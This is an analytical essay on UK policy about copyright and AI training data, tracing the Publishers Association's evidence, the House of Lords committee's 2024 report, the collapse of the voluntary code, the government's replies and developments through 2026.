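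The association clearly stood to benefit from these findings. It released them shortly before the government was due to announce its policy, and Conway used them to demand that ministers rule out any copyright exception and legislate for transparency, according to Research Information's *Publishers call for AI transparency and copyright protection*. In November 2023 he had told the committee that LLM developers "are not currently licensing" published content, yet by his association's own account some training deals existed by then.

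Other evidence confirms that direct licensing has grown. Newton-Rex counted at least 30 very large deals before 2025, and said that HarperCollins was licensing books to AI companies for $5,000 each. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) puts known revenue from AI data licensing since 2023 at $3.2 billion. PLS also has an interest in promoting the market, and the figure does not show how much went to British publishers.

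Both sides can use this growth as evidence. The association says that a working market makes an exception unnecessary. Antony Walker of the trade body techUK argued that detailed disclosure could not be essential for setting a price, since companies had agreed large deals in the United States without any transparency rules. His argument is sound for large publishers selling material that a developer cannot easily get elsewhere, but it does not help a novelist whose book is already in a pirated dataset.

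Not all the deals show that developers accept the need for permission. Selhi distinguished content deals, in which a company pays for good files and metadata, from copyright licences. She said DACS had offered AI companies a collection of around 200,000 images and found no buyer, probably because the companies thought they could get the pictures for free.

Collective licensing, the other half of Conway's model, has been much slower. In April 2025 PLS and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society announced that the Copyright Licensing Agency would develop a generative AI licence for rightsholders who could not negotiate their own deals, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The agency's *Development of CLA Generative AI Licence* gave the planned launch date as the third quarter of that year. In December the agency's general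 counsel, Serena Dederding, told the committee that the licence would come within the next year and that the market was "in its early stages".

PLS began inviting publishers to join a collective scheme on 10 March 2026 and planned an online store where AI companies could pay for content, according to *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026). Publishers opt in and can still make direct deals, as Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains. That spring, however, the law firm Proskauer noted that no collective licence for training was operational. In the autumn PLS still called collective licensing a "possible route", and no AI developer appears to have announced buying a training licence through the scheme. PLS has made more progress with narrower permissions, which cover employees who put published works into AI tools. It told the UK Parliament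 in 2025 that it had already developed these.

The small start-ups and rightsholders that Conway hoped to help are therefore still waiting. Ali said start-ups had approached smaller rightsholders and received no reply, because the rightsholders were holding out for deals with larger AI companies. In February 2026 almost 40 independent publishers sent letters of claim to several leading developers, the first coordinated action of its kind in the UK, according to Lewis Silkin.

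## What the committee concluded and how the government replied

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 2 February 2024, four days before the government announced that talks on a voluntary code had failed. The committee agreed with the Publishers Association on fairness and on most of the remedies, but it did not say that training is unlawful. In its reply, the government accepted that developers should disclose more about their training data and committed to little else.

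### What the report took from Conway

The copyright chapter (paragraphs 228 to 259) names Conway in four paragraphs, which cover his allegation of infringement (235), his view of the temporary copies exception (240), and his comments on a "legislative handbrake" (248) and a searchable repository (257). The committee presents all four as his opinions. Its own findings are mainly in paragraphs 245 and 246, and its recommendations are in 247, 249, 252, 256 and 259.

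Paragraph 235 merges two of Conway's points. It reports him as saying there was "clear evidence from model outputs" that developers had used Books3. In the transcript, he first said publishers knew that LLMs had ingested the Books3 titles, and then, separately, that the models' outputs could only come from published books. The merged claim is harder to defend because outputs cannot show where a developer got a book. The paragraph also reports Conway as alleging that developers broke "UK law", but the transcript says "IP law". The report's wording is more specific, which makes it more open to the objection that much of the copying took place abroad.

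Paragraph 240 says that Conway agreed with Bosher's narrow reading of the temporary copies exception. Conway reached roughly that conclusion, but by misreading the condition about economic significance. The report leaves out his reasoning, so a reader would not know about the mistake.

### What the committee found

The committee asked ministers what they thought the law was. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, answered that it depended on the context and that he worried about committing himself. The committee said it was disappointed, and it doubted that waiting for the courts was practical, citing Conway in support. Rob Sherman of Meta had also expected the question to take "a decade or more" to work through the courts. The committee had good reason to accept this point, since the publishers and a developer agreed on it.

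The committee's central finding was that it is unfair for technology firms to use rightsholders' data commercially, and make vast sums from it, without permission or compensation. It added that the value of LLMs "does not warrant the violation of copyright law or its underpinning principles". This comes close to accusing developers of breaking the law, but in the next paragraph the committee called the application of the law to LLMs "complex", and it never decided in the chapter whether the temporary copies exception covers training.

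The committee also found that the legal framework was failing to reward creators and to prevent others from using their work without permission. It did not say whether the law already forbids unlicensed training but is too hard to enforce, or whether the law has a gap. Conway's position relied on the first explanation, because he wanted the government only to confirm that copyright applied. A gap would weaken his claim that developers were already infringing.

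In its first recommendation, the committee asked the government to publish its view on whether copyright law sufficiently protects rightsholders and, if there is major uncertainty, to set out options for changing the law. This was riskier for publishers than the statement Conway had requested, because ministers could have replied that the law did not protect rightsholders, and developers could then have quoted that reply.

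The committee added a deadline to Conway's proposal on the voluntary talks. It said that if the talks had not settled the dispute by spring 2024, the government should set out options and prepare to resolve it "definitively", with legislation if necessary.

The committee made no recommendation on several things the association had wanted, including payment for past use, a regulator for intellectual property, and attribution. On attribution, Jonas Andrulis of the German developer Aleph Alpha had told the committee that nobody could trace a word or sentence in a model's output to a handful of sources. The committee also proposed nothing about models trained abroad, although Camrose had told it that moving training to another jurisdiction was "quite straightforward" for someone who intended to infringe.

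### Neutral on opt-in and opt-out

The committee did not choose between opt-in and opt-out. It said the code must ensure that creators could fully exercise their rights "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis".

Stability AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha had supported opt-outs. Stability AI warned that requiring licences before data mining would "stifle AI development" and push it to more permissive countries. Getty Images replied that copyright law requires permission in advance, and Publishers' Licensing Services shared Bosher's objection that an opt-out comes too late for models already trained. The committee's neutrality is hard to reconcile with its statement that copyright exists to stop people using works without permission, since an opt-out allows such use until the owner objects. The committee may have wanted to give the negotiators some flexibility.

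DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, said publishers cannot always tell whether a web crawler is collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training. Because they depend on search engines for readers, they hesitate to block crawlers from the largest firms. The committee recommended that developers state what their crawlers are for. This would help publishers when a company runs separate crawlers for search and training, but if one crawler does both, a publisher must still either allow its text to be used for training or lose search traffic.

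### The failure of the voluntary code

The code came from a review of technology regulation by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. He recommended that the government clarify how intellectual property law relates to generative AI, and ministers agreed in March 2023. The Intellectual Property Office's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023) explains that the code was meant to make data mining licences more available while protecting rightsholders. It also says that ministers could consider legislation if the parties did not agree, which was already a weak form of the handbrake Conway later asked for.

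The IPO's working group first met on 5 June 2023. Its members included OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, the BBC, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright* (2024). Getty Images was also a member while it was suing another member, Stability AI. The blog criticises the IPO for choosing the members without a public call and publishing no minutes or agendas. The terms of reference did not require participants to endorse the group's output on behalf of their employers, so even an agreed draft might not have bound any company.

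Camrose had hoped for a code by the end of 2023. The group asked the IPO for more time to prepare a draft, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament. But Pinsent Masons' *UK AI copyright code initiative abandoned* reports that the whole group last met on 12 October 2023. Almost four weeks later, on 7 November, Conway told the Lords that he supported the talks.

The Financial Times reported on 5 February 2024 that plans for a code on AI and copyright had been shelved. The Next Web's *UK fails to reach consensus on AI copyright code* (2024) lists the newspaper among the organisations the IPO had consulted. On 6 February the government confirmed that the group could not agree an effective code. Ministers from the science and culture departments would instead hold their own discussions with both sides and "soon set out further proposals". Michelle Donelan, the science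 and technology secretary, told the Lords committee that afternoon that the talks had found some "commonality" on transparency, and she did not rule out legislation.

The group met in private, so it is hard to know why it failed. Conway had predicted that the talks would fail unless technology companies acknowledged that copyright applied. The government said only that the issues were challenging, and nothing it published contradicts him.

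The collapse of the talks undid much of the committee's work. Three of its five copyright recommendations concerned the talks or the code they were meant to produce, including one for a mechanism to check training data. The committee's demand that ministers set out options if the talks failed still applied.

### The government's reply

Ministers did not do so in their reply, which Donelan (2024) sent to the committee on 17 April and UK Parliament published on 2 May. In the introduction, the government promises to respond to each recommendation, but it answers all the copyright recommendations together in one short section. The table compares the association's 2023 requests with the committee's recommendations and the government's response.

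| The association's request | The committee's recommendation | The government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that copyright applies to training | Publish a view on whether the law protects rightsholders sufficiently, with options for changing it if there is major uncertainty (247) | Copying needs a licence or an exception, but how the law applies to AI is disputed and the courts must decide current cases. No options |
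| A voluntary code, with legislation if talks fail | If there is no resolution by spring 2024, set out options and prepare to legislate if necessary (249) | The talks failed. Ministers will gather more views. No deadline or promise to legislate |
| Permission before developers use a work | A code that lets creators exercise their rights, by opt-in or opt-out. Developers to say what their crawlers are for (252) | Nothing on opt-in or opt-out. Discussions about crawlers are under way |
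| Payment through direct and collective licences | Work with licensing agencies and others on large, high-quality data sources, and use public procurement to encourage good practice (256) | Welcomes market deals and describes collective licensing as one approach. Work on access to data continues. Nothing on procurement |
| Disclosure of works used, ideally in a searchable repository | A mechanism in the code for rightsholders to check training data (259) | Developers should be more transparent. Ministers will explore what is feasible and proportionate |
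| Attribution of sources in outputs | None | More transparency is needed here too |
| Redress for past use | None | None |
| UK rules for models trained abroad | None | Will work with other countries to understand their approaches |

The government's statement about licences and exceptions is correct, and it supports Conway's premise that copying a book requires permission. It doesn't address whether any exception covers commercial training, which is the point developers dispute.

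Donelan said the government was silent because it should not comment on ongoing court cases. That is a reasonable ground for refusing to predict who will win a lawsuit, but the committee had asked whether the law protected rightsholders well enough and how it might change. Ministers can answer those questions without discussing any particular case.

The association had the most success on transparency. The government agreed that rightsholders should be better able to find out whether developers had used their work. It also supported more transparency about attribution, although the committee had made no recommendation on that. But it did not propose a mechanism for either, and its reply did not include the further proposals it had promised in February.

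### The letters of May 2024

Baroness Stowell (2024) responded to the government's reply on the day Parliament published it. She called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and compared the failed round tables on copyright with the roughly £400 million that she said ministers had allocated to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The reply gives the figure as £100 million. Her comparison holds even at that figure, because the round tables had ended without producing anything.

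She also rejected the argument about court cases, writing that ministers could say they intended to remove the legal uncertainty without breaching the convention against discussing active proceedings. She concluded that the government was avoiding taking sides, and that its reluctance to act "amounts to a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". That conclusion is harsh, since the government had at least endorsed transparency, but delay did favour developers, who could keep training models while rightsholders waited.

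Her letter went beyond the February report in one sentence: "Ultimately, copyright law needs updating to ensure legal clarity." The report had recommended options for new legislation only if the government found major uncertainty. The association could welcome the pressure, but she thought the law was unclear, and Conway had given her committee a different view.

Conway called the reply "deeply disappointing", according to The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report* (2024). He welcomed the government's support for licensing and transparency but saw no "tangible commitments" against mass copyright infringement, and he wanted a timetable.

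He had been much happier in February, when he said in a Publishers Association statement that the committee had backed many of the association's key arguments. He listed permission or compensation, licensing, transparency and legislation if necessary. That list is fair, but the statement's opening is less so. It describes the report as calling for action "in the face of mass infringement", which was the association's allegation and not a finding of the committee.

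Donelan (2024) answered Stowell on 16 May. She repeated that the issue was complex but now accepted that a solution "may require legal clarification of the copyright framework", along with new technical tools to give developers access and creators control. She had also agreed with her American counterpart to make copyright and AI a focus of their discussions. Her letter was the government's clearest admission that existing law might not be enough, but the government had no time to act on it. The Prime Minister called a general election on 22 May, the day before Parliament published the letter, and his party lost.

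### The Lords debate of November 2024

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, under a Labour government. Lord Vallance, whose review had led to the failed code, replied for the government as a minister. Hansard, Parliament's official record, published the debate as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

Stowell said she had not been impressed by the new government either. She noted that Vallance had advocated an opt-out in a previous role, and said an opt-out would need to give rightsholders a way to check that developers had respected their refusals, with meaningful sanctions for developers who broke the rules. At present, she said, a publisher's only option was a risky court case, probably for a very limited payout. She welcomed the growth in licensing deals but noted that critics suspected the deals served as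 an insurance policy for large technology companies and strengthened their position.

Other members of the committee were blunter than their report. Baroness Featherstone said that copyright law was "absolutely clear". She then quoted the report's merged version of Conway's evidence, so Hansard now also contains the claim that outputs had revealed the use of Books3. She also opposed an opt-out, partly because artists cannot control every web address where their work appears.

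Camrose, by then in opposition, told the House that any solution that ignored offshoring was "not very far from pointless", because a developer that disliked UK rules could collect the same works elsewhere. Conway's evidence had largely passed over this problem. Camrose proposed an international technical standard that would mark a work's copyright status, owner and licence terms. This would make refusals and licences easier for crawlers to read, but it would not help with books that pirates had already copied without the mark. It also would not give UK law any power over a developer abroad.

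Vallance agreed that offshoring was a crucial issue and promised a formal consultation "shortly". He did not say whether the government preferred an opt-out.

By then the committee was apparently no longer neutral. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The future of news* (2024) went to the printers on 12 November, before the debate, and came out on 25 November. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, welcomed the report's warning against a "flawed and unenforceable opt out regime" in *Future of News Report Highlights Huge Importance Of Copyright to Creative Sectors* (2024), though it may have put the point more strongly than the committee did.

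### Policy since December 2024

In December 2024, the government published the promised consultation, the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024). The government's preferred option was to let developers train on copyright works unless the rightsholder opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected this, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). For the association, the proposal was worse than the uncertainty of 2023, because it would have given commercial developers a copyright exception they did not have under existing law.

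The dispute then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Peers repeatedly voted to make developers disclose the copyright works they used, but the House of Commons removed the requirement each time. The Act that Parliament passed in June 2025 instead obliged the government to report on copyright and AI. That December, ministers published a first progress statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

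On 6 March 2026 the Lords committee published a second report, on AI, copyright and the creative industries. It favoured licensing and payment over broad exceptions, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. It also warned that generative AI posed "substantial material risks to the work and livelihoods of individual creators", quoted in Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. In 2024 the committee had argued mostly from principle and from rightsholders' potential losses, but in 2026 it said creators were already feeling the effects.

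The government laid its own report and an impact assessment before Parliament on 18 March, having dropped its preference for an opt-out. Dropping that preference removed the immediate threat to publishers but did not give them the statement, the licensing rules or the disclosure duty that Conway had sought. The government replied to the committee on 15 May, and Slaughter and May found that the reply largely repeated what the government had said in March. The Commons culture committee was still waiting for a plan of action in October, two and a half years after the Lords committee's original deadline.
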